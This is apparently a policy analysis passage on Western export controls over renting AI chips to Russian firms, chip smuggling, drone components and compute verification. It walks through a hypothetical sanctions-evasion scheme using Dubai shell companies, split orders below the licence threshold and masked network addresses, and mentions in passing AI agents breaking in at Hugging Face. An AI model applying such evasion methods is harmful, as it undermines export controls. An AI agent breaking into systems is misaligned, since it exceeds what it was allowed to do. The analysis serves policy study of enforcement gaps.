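It is unclear whether anyone has looked for Russian customers renting AI compute abroad. Yle, Bloomberg and The Insider worked mainly from customs data, and WireScreen from advertisements for hardware. Rentals appear in the provider's billing records and the customer's bank statements, which are private. The lack of known rentals is therefore much weaker evidence that they don't happen than it would be for server shipments, where dozens of reporters have searched the records.

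Armenia and Kazakhstan look like two of the more promising places for a Russian tenant. Both have many Russian-speaking engineers and are building data centres around Nvidia chips. Yandex Cloud sells computing from a site in Kazakhstan, but it cannot lawfully equip the site with H100s, because BIS treats Russian-owned companies abroad like companies in Russia. A Kazakh-owned data centre can expect a licence for H100s, and until November 2026 American export law did little to stop it renting the chips to a firm in Moscow.

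Chinese cloud providers are politically close to Russia, but their own customers are short of chips. The Gulf has more capacity, but the American licences for the big Emirati projects come with security conditions, which presumably make it hard for a Russian company to use those projects undetected.

Many Russian companies also have reasons to keep their computing in Russia. Russian law requires them to store citizens' personal data in databases inside the country, which makes foreign clouds awkward for banks and hospitals. Microsoft's withdrawal showed them that a foreign provider can cut them off at a few weeks' notice. A small AI developer that trains on public text doesn't have the data problem, but it could still lose access halfway through training.

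### What the law left open until 2025

For most of the war, no Western law clearly banned renting AI chips to a Russian company that was not itself under sanctions. American export controls cover goods, software and technology that leave the country or change hands abroad. BIS advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network fell outside these controls, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Export law therefore barred an American company from shipping H100s to Russia but not from renting a customer there remote access to them.

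In 2024 the US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, barred Americans from supplying anyone in Russia with IT consultancy and design services. It also barred Americans from supplying them with IT support and cloud services, but only for business management software and for industrial design and manufacturing software. The ban took effect on 12 September 2024 (Cleary Gottlieb, *U.S., UK and EU Sanctions Alignment*, 2024). OFAC (2024) defines "cloud-based services" as the supply of software and associated services over the internet. Renting bare chips, on which the customer runs its own code, does not obviously fit that definition. The ban on consultancy might apply if the provider's engineers helped to set up the training software.

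OFAC's ban is also limited to services for "any person located in the Russian Federation", including services supplied indirectly, so it does not automatically apply to a Russian company's subsidiary in Dubai. However, Americans may not rent anything to customers on the Treasury's main sanctions list, such as Sberbank. The United Kingdom had barred IT consultancy for Russia since December 2022, but Cleary Gottlieb notes that it had not copied the American and European limits on specific software.

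The EU closed the gap first, with a ban in its 19th sanctions package, announced on 23 October 2025 (European Commission, *EU adopts 19th package of sanctions against Russia*, 2025). Since 25 November 2025, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring, EU companies may not provide the Russian government or Russian entities with AI services or high-performance computing, including access to GPUs. Before that, the Commission did not regard cloud services in general as part of the existing ban on IT consultancy.

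The Commission's guidance of 22 January 2026 leaves little doubt that the EU ban covers chip rental, including virtual machines with GPUs, whole servers rented without software, access to clusters through an API, and time on supercomputers. The ban also covers hosted AI models, so an EU company may not let a Russian firm query its chatbot through an API. Squire Patton Boggs' *EU Sanctions Update* (2026) advised companies to review existing contracts and record how they decided whether the ban applied to them.

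| Rule | In force since | Customers it covers | What it restricts | Minimum size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Treasury services ban | 12 September 2024 | Anyone located in Russia | IT consultancy and design; support and cloud services for business-management and industrial-design software | None |
| EU services ban | 25 November 2025 | Russian government; entities established in Russia | Hosted AI models, AI platforms, time on GPUs and supercomputers | None |
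| US data-centre rule | 19 November 2026 | Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Country Group D:5 or Macau | Supplying AI chips to data centres that serve those companies | 12,000,000 TPP |

The EU ban is weaker for Russian firms' foreign subsidiaries. The Commission says EU companies may in principle serve a Russian firm's subsidiary outside Russia, but not if the service is really for the benefit of the Russian parent. A Dutch provider with a customer in Yerevan therefore has to know who will use the trained model, which is harder to establish than who signed the contract. EU companies can't avoid the ban by working through their own subsidiaries in third countries, since the Commission may treat that as indirect supply.

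### How the American rule works

BIS published a rule on 19 November 2026, effective the same day. BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule, which is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) regulates the chips that go into a data centre, but BIS still does not treat renting them out as an export. For example, if a Thai operator orders 2,000 H100s and plans to rent 1,000 of them to a developer in Moscow, a seller that knows about the plan needs a licence to ship the chips. Export law defines knowledge broadly.

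If the operator instead buys the chips for Thai customers and signs up the Moscow developer a year later, BIS requires a licence from the operator, or from whoever else makes the transfer, because the chips have a new use. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that this applies even if the company that has the chips took no part in the original sale. An American chip also stays subject to the rule when it is put inside a foreign-made server.

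A customer's nationality depends on its headquarters and its ultimate parent company, so a Moscow firm's subsidiary in Almaty counts as Russian. The rule applies to every country in Group D:5, including Russia, although BIS does not name Russia in its account of the rule and press coverage concentrated on China. BIS wrote the limits for data centres anywhere that serve companies from those countries, though Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, described them as applying to data centres in embargoed countries.

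BIS reviews applications case by case, a milder standard than the presumption of denial it applies to exports of the same chips to a Russian company. The difference probably matters more for China than for Russia, given how Washington has treated Russian applications since 2022.

#### Where 12 million TPP falls

A licence is necessary only if the data centre gives the customer access to more than 12,000,000 TPP. TPP is the measure of chip speed that export law uses, and an H100 has about 15,800:

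12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips, or 95 servers with eight chips each

Because the limit is set in TPP, customers reach it with fewer chips as chips get faster. A customer would need about 2,400 A100s to reach it, or about 225 B300s (28 servers), which are 3.4 times as fast as H100s. The Indonesian data centre that was to serve INF Tech had more than seven times the limit.

For Russia, 760 H100s is a large number. They have nearly two-thirds of the computing power of Yandex's three supercomputers from 2021, and amount to a tenth of Shreya's confirmed deliveries. At peak speed they would take about five months to perform 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and in practice about a year. A company that stays just below the limit could therefore train a substantial model, though one well behind the frontier.

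No American rule seems to forbid renting 700 H100s to a Russian company that is not under sanctions. American providers are unlikely to rent to one, since they left Russia years ago and their banks dislike Russian payments. A Malaysian provider might.

BIS's wording leaves unclear whether the limit applies to each customer separately or to customers combined. Its explanation of the licence requirement refers to access for "an entity" with its headquarters in a listed country, while its summary refers to "companies". If ten Russian firms each rented 100 H100s in the same data centre, each would use 1.6 million TPP, far below the limit, but together they would use 15.8 million. If BIS adds the customers together, the operator needs a licence and must know where even quite small customers have their headquarters. If BIS counts each one separately, the operator can ignore them all. Morrison Foerster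 calls the limit and how BIS adds up usage key issues for companies to raise in the public comments, due by 19 January 2027.

BIS adds up the capacity of "linked" data centres, which are networked to share work and copy data as if they were one site, so an operator can't avoid the rule by putting 500 H100s in each of two connected buildings. A customer can still rent 700 chips from each of two unrelated providers. Training a single model across both clusters would be hard, but they would work well for running a finished model, because each copy can answer its own users.

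#### Existing customers and recommender systems

Data centres already selling this much computing power to covered companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. After that, operators who continue without one may "face future export restrictions", which presumably means trouble buying more chips. Johnson took the 90 days to apply to pending chip sales, but shipments already on their way have a separate 30-day allowance, with conditions. Morrison Foerster describes some of BIS's statements about past rentals as "contestable". BIS advised for years that renting was outside its rules, and an operator who relied on that advice would have a decent argument in court.

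BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people, because it reasoned that they do not pose the same threat to national security. VK, the Russian social network, could presumably rent thousands of H100s abroad to rank its users' feeds without an American licence, as long as no other sanction applied. The same chips could train a language model at night, so an operator that relies on the exemption needs to know what its customer runs. Cloud providers normally try not to look at customers' workloads. The EU ban covers GPU rental to Russian companies whatever the chips are used for, so a Finnish data centre could not accept the same order.

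### Licences for five more countries

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them inside those countries, whoever the final user is. BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files reports, and the Commerce Secretary can add more countries. The rule also restores earlier licence requirements for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. It formally withdraws the Biden administration's plan for worldwide chip licensing, which BIS had never enforced.

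Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that BIS published no country-specific evidence and did not show that new licences would achieve more than better enforcement of the old rules. The choice of countries fits the Chinese trade better than the Russian one. Of the five, Thailand appears in Yle's data and Malaysia in several Russian cases, but the list omits India, Türkiye and the UAE, which have all supplied Russia.

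The Shreya case shows how much the list leaves out. Dell assembles servers in Malaysia, and chips shipped to its own plant there would qualify for the American exemption as long as someone files the reports. Dell could then sell the finished servers to an Indian customer without a licence, because India is not on the list. The new requirement would apply if a Malaysian reseller had bought the servers first, which may have happened.

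Governments in the region have reacted cautiously. Singapore's digital and trade ministries were consulting affected companies and said they "do not condone" using ties to Singapore to get around other countries' export controls, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026). They did not promise to enforce the American rule.

### Where the idea of checking cloud customers came from

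Banks have long had to establish who their customers are and where their money comes from. In October 2023, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, proposed similar checks for cloud providers. The US government would set a threshold of computing power high enough to exclude ordinary customers and revise it as technology changed. Providers would verify the identity of customers above the threshold, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government.

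Egan and Heim thought customer checks by cloud providers had an advantage over controls on chip sales. A government has to decide once whether to block a chip sale, before it knows how the buyer will behave, while a cloud provider controls exactly how much computing power each customer gets and can suspend access at any time. Egan and Heim also thought the providers' reports would give officials early warning of unusually large training runs.

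In January 2024, BIS proposed a rule that would have required American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers, including the people who own them, and to report those training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The identity checks stemmed from an order President Trump signed in January 2021, and the reporting requirement from President Biden's AI order of October 2023. BIS had not finished the rule when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

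The Remote Access Security Act would amend the 2018 export control law to give BIS the authority to license remote access to controlled chips and punish violations, as it does for shipments. Its House sponsor, the New York Republican Michael Lawler, brought it to the floor on 12 January 2026 under a fast procedure for bills with wide support (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The House passed it 369 to 22 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*, 2026).

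The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee (Latham & Watkins, 2026). Senators Dave McCormick, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced the Senate version. Supporters urged Senate leaders to prioritize it in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026), dated 20 February. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) endorsed it four months later. Without waiting for the bill, BIS based its November rule on the chips because its power over them was not in dispute.

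The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate remote access to chips directly. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that current law does not clearly cover rented computing power, and that the Senate version of the bill defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly to fix this completely. Under current law, an operator that bought H100s lawfully in 2024 and rents them to a Moscow firm in 2027 could argue that it has not exported or transferred anything, since the chips have not moved and it still owns them. BIS says that such an operator needs a licence, but a court might disagree.

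### A Moscow firm with a Dubai address

Suppose a Moscow developer wants to rent 1,000 H100s for 90 days, which would cost about $4.3 million. The chips total 15.8 million TPP, which is over the limit. The developer pays an agent to register a company in Dubai with a local resident as director and sole shareholder, and the new company applies to rent the chips from a data centre in Indonesia.

The operator first checks the company's name against the sanctions lists and finds nothing, because the company is a month old. It then asks who owns the company. On paper the Dubai resident does, so there is no Russian parent. BIS rules also cover computing power that a data centre supplies "for" a Russian company, directly or indirectly, so the deal still needs a licence, but only if the operator finds out who the Dubai company is acting for.

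The operator learns a little more from the payment. It sees a transfer from a bank in Dubai. That bank may see that the money came from a payment agent, and the agent's bank may see that it came from Moscow. Neither bank has a duty to share this with an operator in Indonesia.

Technical signs that a customer is Russian are weak evidence. The developer's engineers can connect through a server in Dubai, so the operator sees Emirati network addresses. Their working hours look normal for Dubai, which is only an hour ahead of Moscow. Even a support request in Russian proves little, because many Russians live in Dubai.

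The best clue is that a company with no staff, product or accounts wants to spend $4.3 million in three months. This resembles BIS's bakery example, but genuine AI start-ups can look the same. They can usually be distinguished by investors the operator can call, founders with a record in the field, and a plausible account of what they are building. An operator that insists on these would probably turn the Dubai company away, but one with empty racks and debts might not insist.

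Shreya's suppliers faced an easier version of this test, and the servers still reached Moscow. Customer checks by a cloud provider have a better chance of working because the provider continues to deal with the customer. If a bank or an investigator identifies the real customer in the second month, the provider can close the account the same day, while a supplier cannot recover a server that is already in Moscow. The developer would still have the copies of the model it saved during training, so with two-thirds of the work done, it could look for another provider and finish there.

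The developer could also form two Dubai companies and rent 700 H100s through each, using two unrelated operators. Neither order would reach the limit, and neither operator would know about the other. Only someone who received reports from both could notice that two new companies with the same director had ordered similar clusters in the same month. The November rule relies on each operator's knowledge of its own customers. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, operators would report to the government, which might connect the two orders, but only if the scheme's threshold were below 700 chips.

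### Cost, privacy and providers out of reach

Cloud companies object to the cost of checks, which Bureaucracy Times lists among the questions that BIS left open. The cost is small for large customers, since a thorough investigation costing $20,000 would add about 0.6% to a $3.3 million contract. For small customers it can exceed the revenue, since somebody who rents one H100 for ten hours pays $20. Egan and Heim proposed a threshold, and BIS adopted one. The EU has no threshold, so strictly speaking a European provider has to avoid even the Russian customer who spends $20. In practice it will probably only block Russian addresses and bank cards, which a student in Moscow with a foreign card can get around.

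Exempting small accounts from customer checks lets some Russian use continue. A hundred Russians renting eight H100s each would together have 800, more than the American limit, but they could not easily combine them to train one large model. The exemption therefore matters less if the aim is to stop Russia from training frontier AI, which needs a large cluster, than if it is to prevent any military use, for which eight chips may be enough.

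Privacy is a more serious objection, because customers keep trade secrets and medical records in the cloud and do not want providers to read them. Supporters can reply that the provider only needs to know who the customer is and how many chips it uses, which it already needs to know for billing. That information is enough for the headquarters test but not for the recommender exemption, which depends on what the chips are doing. A customer could sign a statement that it runs a recommender system, but the provider would have to trust the customer to tell the truth.

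Strict rules may also reward providers for not asking who their customers are. An operator that learns its customer is Russian must apply for a licence or give up the contract, so it can protect its revenue by not finding out. To counter this, BIS requires "robust due diligence", including on indirect ownership, and can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. But enforcement still requires investigators, and BIS has few people in Jakarta or Almaty.

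The US has leverage over foreign cloud providers mostly because they need more Nvidia chips. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It threatens those countries with import restrictions and tighter licensing, and the companies involved with being added to the Entity List. These threats matter more to a Malaysian operator that hopes to expand than to one that already has all the chips it wants, at least until those chips are out of date.

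A Chinese cloud that runs on smuggled Nvidia chips will not apply for an American licence, because it would have to admit where the chips came from. One that runs on Huawei's Ascends has no American chips for the rule to cover. Russian companies that wanted to rent from Chinese clouds would probably have to wait behind Chinese customers, as Sberbank has when trying to buy chips.

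## What the leaked compute can be used for

Shreya, the Mumbai pharmaceutical distributor, sent Russia a confirmed 7,984 H100s in five months of 2024. That is a tiny share of the world's AI computing power, but a developer with all of them in one place could train a large language model, and an arms maker could do a lot with far fewer. How much leakage a government can tolerate therefore depends on what it wants the controls to prevent.

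### Training a large model

The length of a training run is the number of operations it needs divided by the speed the chips actually reach. If Shreya's H100s averaged 35% of their peak of 989 trillion operations per second, together they would manage:

7,984 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.35 ≈ 2.8 × 10^18 operations per second

At that speed, 10^25 operations (the EU's threshold for systemic risk) would take about 42 days, and 10^26 would take about 14 months.

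This assumes that one owner has all the chips in one building, with enough electricity and fast links between the servers. The 998 servers would draw about 10 megawatts at full load, before cooling. Nobody has shown that such a cluster exists. Two trading companies imported the servers and may have sold them on to dozens of customers. A customer who got a quarter of the servers would need five and a half months to reach 10^25.

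Breakdowns would slow the work too. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, mostly from hardware faults. A cluster half that size might stop about four times a day, and a Russian owner can't order replacement parts from Dell.

Shreya's chips could in principle do enough arithmetic to train a model near the 2026 frontier. They would need fourteen months for 10^26 operations, which looked like a safe margin while people assumed that the leading labs used far more. On 4 December 2026, Kaplan disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year had used less than 10^26. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that these included models that had advanced the frontier, and that some had used much less (凤凰网, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026).

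A Russian lab with those chips still could not train a Claude model. McCandlish credits better algorithms for much of the recent progress and thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, so a developer without those methods would need more operations to get the same result. The word "most" also allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov noted in the comments on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, that the statement is consistent with Anthropic having used more than 10^26 operations for its largest models, Mythos and Fable.

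### What Russian developers have built

Ведомости's *«Сбер» представил новые модели GigaChat и Kandinsky* (2026) reported that Sberbank presented its newest language models, GigaChat 4 and the smaller GigaChat 4 37B, on 26 November 2026. The main selling point, according to CNews' *Сбербанк представил GigaChat 4* (2026), is that the model can handle a complex multi-step task as a whole, while earlier versions handled parts of it.

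In July Sberbank released GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, free to users and as open source for developers (Ведомости, *«Сбер» представил новую флагманскую ИИ-модель GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, 2026). The model uses Sberbank's own architecture with "linear attention" (VerKo, *Доступна в «ГигаЧате»: Сбер представил флагманскую ИИ-модель GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, 2026). An ordinary model compares each new word with every earlier one, so the computation needed rises quickly as texts get longer. Linear attention keeps a running summary instead, so computation grows only in proportion to length. This is sensible work for a company short of chips, though developers with plenty of chips do it too.

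An older model gives an idea of the computing involved. GigaChat 3 Ultra, from November 2025, has 702 billion parameters but uses only 36 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, two to make a prediction and four to work out the corrections:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

Training GigaChat 3 Ultra on 15 trillion tokens, about what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for a model of nearly the same size, would take 3.2 × 10^24 operations. Shreya's chips could do that in two weeks, and a thousand H100s in about three and a half months. The Russia Program wrote that Russian companies can adapt existing models on small clusters but cannot train them from scratch. By this estimate, the second claim is too strong, and Sberbank says it did train GigaChat 3 Ultra from scratch.

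It is harder to establish how good the Russian models are, because their developers mostly publish scores on Russian-language tests. *GigaChat Family* (2025), a paper on Sberbank's models, used MERA, a set of such tests scored from 0 to 1. GigaChat 2 MAX scored 0.67 overall and 0.58 on questions from the Russian school-leaving exam, while a small open version scored 0.51 overall. These results are a year and a half old and are weak evidence of how GigaChat 4 compares with the current Claude or GPT.

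People in the industry estimated in September 2025 that Russian AI was about six months behind the global leaders, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russian AI accelerates but sanctions leave it trailing global leaders* (2025). They had products to sell, which gave them a reason to understate the gap, and their estimate is hard to reconcile with Kiselev's description of GigaChat as a niche product for the state sector. It is more plausible for companies that start from a foreign model, because they inherit most of its abilities.

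Many Russian companies build on existing models instead of training their own from scratch. T-Bank made its T-lite and T-pro models, released in late 2024, by further training Alibaba's open Qwen 2.5 models on Russian web pages, books and code, and it based a later version on Qwen 3. The bank says building on an existing model saves up to 90% of the cost of training from scratch. Yandex said in 2025 that it had used a Qwen model as the starting point for YandexGPT 5 Pro. The Russia Program also cites reports that some of Sberbank's products began as Chinese models.

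If T-Bank's 90% saving applies to computing as well as money, adapting a model the size of GigaChat 3 Ultra takes about 3.2 × 10^23 operations. A company with 32 eight-chip servers could do this in six weeks. Later training can also improve a model considerably. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same results after the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own index of capabilities.

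Chip controls do nothing about this route. The Chinese developer has already done most of the computing, and anyone can download the result.

### Chips, money and people

It is hard to tell how much of Russia's lag in AI is due to sanctions. In 2025, Maxim Malyshev, who runs the Russian digital agency Notamedia, attributed the lag to Russian companies starting later and having less computing power and less training data.

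High interest rates add nearly as much to the cost of a Russian cloud as the largest possible mark-up on Shreya's servers. The Russian central bank's rate has been near 15% or higher for most of the time since late 2023. Even together, the interest and the mark-up would not keep a bank of Sberbank's size from buying a few thousand H100s.

Electricity is a constraint locally rather than nationally. Russian data centres had grid connections for about 2.6 gigawatts in April 2024, roughly 1% of the country's generating capacity. Shreya's servers would need perhaps 13 megawatts including cooling, or 0.5% of that connected capacity. But a company that wants that much power in Moscow has to find a site there, where the price of rack space rose 35% in 2024.

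Emigration is probably more serious. Maksut Shadaev, the digital minister, told parliament in December 2022 that about 100,000 IT specialists had left that year, a tenth of the workforce. Only a few hundred people in any country know how to run a large training cluster, so losing some of them would do disproportionate damage. Kiselev gives the example of Plata, a digital bank in Latin America whose founders had all worked at Tinkoff (now T-Bank) and took their experience in credit scoring and fraud detection with them.

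The small size of the Russian market may be the most important limit. An industry forecast put Russian revenue from generative AI at 23.4 billion roubles ($280 million) for 2025, less than the roughly $300 million that Shreya's servers alone cost. American labs, by contrast, can borrow against billions of dollars in sales. In a market as small as Russia's, T-Bank's choice of Qwen makes sense even for a company that could buy chips legally, so it is poor evidence of a chip shortage.

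AI labs usually use more compute on experiments before the final training run than on the run itself, and a popular chatbot needs thousands of chips to answer its users. A Russian team with 2,000 H100s could train a model like GigaChat, but might then have to choose between serving it and developing the next one.

Chips would clearly be the main limit for a Russian company trying to match the biggest American projects. The record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 launched in August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Colossus 1 opened with about 100,000 H100s. Four doublings later the record would be around 1.6 million H100-equivalents, and Shreya's deliveries equal 0.5% of that. Nobody could buy enough chips for such a cluster through resellers on Telegram, even if Russia had much better courts and universities.

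### Small computers in drones and missiles

Ukraine's military intelligence agency publishes a database of foreign parts recovered from Russian weapons. On 13 November 2026 it held 6,377 component records, nine of them for Nvidia parts (Jackson, 2026, *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles*). The weapons with Nvidia parts include Zala reconnaissance drones, the Lancet (which circles over an area until it attacks), Shahed-type attack drones, the V2U attack drone and the S-71M "Monochrome" cruise missile. The New York Times has also reported Nvidia parts in the Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone.

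Nine of the 6,377 records is about 0.1%, but that percentage means very little because each record describes a kind of part, and the same part may be in every drone of that model that Russia builds.

The parts that investigators describe in detail are Jetson modules, which are complete computers a little larger than a credit card, with a small graphics processor. In a drone, a Jetson can run a neural network that picks out a vehicle in the camera image and keeps the drone pointed at it. Jamming the radio link is one of the main defences against drones, but a drone that steers itself through the last stretch no longer needs the link. TechSpot reports a Jetson Orin in the V2U, a drone that uses AI, and another in the MS001, a Shahed variant that Ukrainian forces shot down in June 2025.

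The evidence of AI use is weaker for the S-71M. *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile* (Leong, 2026) and *Nvidia Jetson chip found in Russian cruise missile, Ukraine claims* (Shilov, 2026) both covered the discovery on 14 August. Shilov writes only that the Jetson module "may indicate" the use of AI. A missile could also carry a Jetson for ordinary image processing.

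The quantities are very different from those in large-model training. Nvidia launched the cheapest Orin kit at $249 in December 2024. It does about 33 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a total processing performance of 264, about a sixtieth of an H100's. Suppose Russia imported 5,000 of them:

5,000 × $249 ≈ $1.25 million

5,000 ÷ 60 ≈ 83 H100-equivalents

The 5,000 modules would cost about as much as five of Shreya's servers. Measured in H100-equivalents, they would amount to only about 1% of Shreya's deliveries, yet they could guide 5,000 drones.

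Smugglers' mark-ups don't do much to keep these modules out of drones either. At four times the normal price, each module would cost about $750 extra. That would add a few per cent at most to the cost of a Shahed-type drone, which is tens of thousands of dollars, though it would matter more for a cheaper drone like the Molniya.

The law is also weaker for this kind of hardware. Shilov points out that governments control exports of AI accelerators but not of hardware that can run AI models locally. The US threshold for AI chips is a performance score of 4,800, eighteen times that of the small kit. Sending a Jetson to Russia still breaks the general American ban on electronics exports, but Nvidia sells the modules to students, developers and start-ups, and few shops will investigate someone who wants to buy ten.

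Large chips also have military uses, because they train the recognition networks that Jetsons run. But training a network that small takes only a few days on one or two H100 servers. A limit on big clusters would therefore not prevent this use, and even a very low leakage rate can supply what a drone factory needs. The controls can make parts slower and less reliable to obtain, which has some value in a war, but they are unlikely to make them unavailable.

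### Hidden chips under a treaty

Some proposals would limit frontier training worldwide by agreement, with inspectors checking that no government or company cheats. Leaked chips would matter under such an agreement because inspectors might not know about them.

The strictest published proposal is probably a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that wants governments to halt work towards superhuman AI. The November 2025 draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. An H100 running at 35% of peak does about 1.1 × 10^22 operations a year, so a cluster of 16 would need nearly six years to reach the limit. The table applies the same rate to other thresholds. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, trace the two higher thresholds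 to the EU's AI Act and the Biden administration's plan for worldwide chip licensing.

| Limit on one training run | Origin | H100s that reach it in a year | Shreya's chips as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | Biden administration's chip-licensing plan | 9,150 | 0.9 |
| 10^25 operations | EU AI Act | 915 | 9 |
| 10^24 operations | Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty | 92 | 87 |

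The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. To rule out a secret year-long training run of 10^25 FLOP, inspectors would have to account for all but 915 of them, or 99.994%. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, they would have to account for 99.94%. No customs service or company register is close to that complete, and published counts of the chips in Russia alone differ by thousands.

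This is a worst case, because it puts every missing chip in one secret cluster. Chips diverted through hundreds of small traders are mostly in hundreds of small lots, and combining them takes money, engineers and a building. But a cluster of 915 H100s draws little more than a megawatt, which probably would not stand out in satellite images or power company records. Inspectors would also have to look beyond the well-known labs. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, and adding Google's and Meta's labs probably still leaves the total under half.

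backslashN called Anthropic's disclosure bad news for most agreements that rely on verifying compute, and singled out Plan A, which would make advances in training methods public. Publishing these methods is safe only if inspectors watch every cluster big enough to use them. If the methods let smaller clusters do the same work, publishing them helps whoever has hidden chips. Another commenter concluded that secret projects are easier than the plan assumed, so a pause could not last as long.

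Nesov answered that it depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. If Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations, and newer methods cut the requirement to a third, a secret project would still need 10^26. These figures are guesses by forum users, but the reasoning is sound. A safe limit also has to fall as methods improve, because after a threefold improvement a hidden cluster of 3,000 H100s can do what 9,000 did before. Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed that regulators lower their threshold for large developers from 10^26 to 10^25. McCandlish says the higher threshold left the AI agents' break-in at Hugging Face that July outside the rules.

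A fixed stock of smuggled chips therefore shrinks relative to the frontier. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and Shreya's five months of deliveries equal about nine hours of shipments at that rate. A government that only wants Russia to stay behind can worry less each year. But the same 8,000 chips can train a better model each year, so a government that wants nobody to build a model with a particular ability outside supervision has to worry more. Kumar and Manning expect between 103 and 306 models to exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, so a Russian model of that size would be unremarkable by then.

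### How far this carries over to China

Russia and China get restricted chips by nearly the same methods. C4ADS describes three ways restricted Nvidia chips reach China: universities buy from companies without credentials, traders ship through Southeast Asia, and chips come in through importers such as Megaspeed whose real owners are hard to identify. Russian buyers use methods similar to the last two.

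Documented cases give a misleading idea of the scale of smuggling in both countries. The chips and shipments that C4ADS could identify for China add up to about $15 million, a twentieth of what Shreya sold to Russia, but they are a small part of the Chinese trade. Epoch AI's median estimate for China is 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, about 80 times Shreya's confirmed total.

If every smuggling route closed, Chinese companies would still have Huawei's output, while Russian companies would have only their existing stock and whatever Huawei could spare. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, runs on its own Ascend chips and has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest data centre. By the estimate above, that is roughly 110,000 H100-equivalents, or fourteen times Shreya's deliveries.

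Russia's small demand makes it harder to cut off than China, although controls ought in principle to hurt it more. A leak of 8,000 H100s might cover a large part of what Russian companies wanted in a year, but it is about 1% of what smugglers have probably brought into China. One determined trader can supply a small market, but smuggling on China's scale takes an industry, which is easier to notice and disrupt. That may be why China's black-market prices jumped after the crackdown of 2026. Success against Chinese smuggling would therefore not mean that the same measures could cut off Russia or an even smaller country.

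The finding about military use applies more readily to Russia. Most of the Chinese universities and institutes that bought the 56 chips have ties to the government and the defence industry. The chips would fill seven servers, which is too few for frontier training but ample for weapons research.

The Chinese and Russian cases are also connected through open models. Russian companies build on Qwen and DeepSeek, which they can download for free, so they benefit from the computing power Chinese developers used to train those models. If some of those developers trained on smuggled Nvidia chips, then chips smuggled into China also help Russia, and Russian customs records won't show it.

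## Would chip tracking have caught these shipments?

Servers should be easier to follow than downloaded models, because each H100 has its own serial number and secret key. Researchers have proposed using these to keep a registry of owners, inspect samples of chips, locate chips by timing their replies to a signal, and make chips that stop working when a licence runs out. Congress may soon require some form of tracking, and Nvidia says it will require tracking for some customers.

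### Registries and spot checks

A chip registry would record the owner and location of each AI chip, and sellers would update it at every resale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of the technical options, compares this to the way governments account for nuclear material. But a trader who plans to ship a server to Moscow will enter a false address in Mumbai, or nothing at all, so somebody has to check the entries.

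*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), reviews ways to check on exported chips. An inspector can visit a data centre and compare serial numbers with the records. But in the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants set out non-working replica servers with the maker's labels and serial-number stickers, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Inspectors therefore need to check that the machines run. Video inspections cost less but are easier to stage.

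A cheaper check would be for BIS, the US export-control agency, to pick serial numbers at random and give each owner 24 to 48 hours to ship that chip to a nearby US embassy or consulate. Grunewald had already suggested this in a paper with Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security. Data centres swap out faulty chips anyway, about 0.45% a year in one American fleet of 1,056 A100s and H100s.

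If BIS recalls a fraction f of all chips each year, its chance of picking at least one of N diverted chips is:

1 − (1 − f)^N

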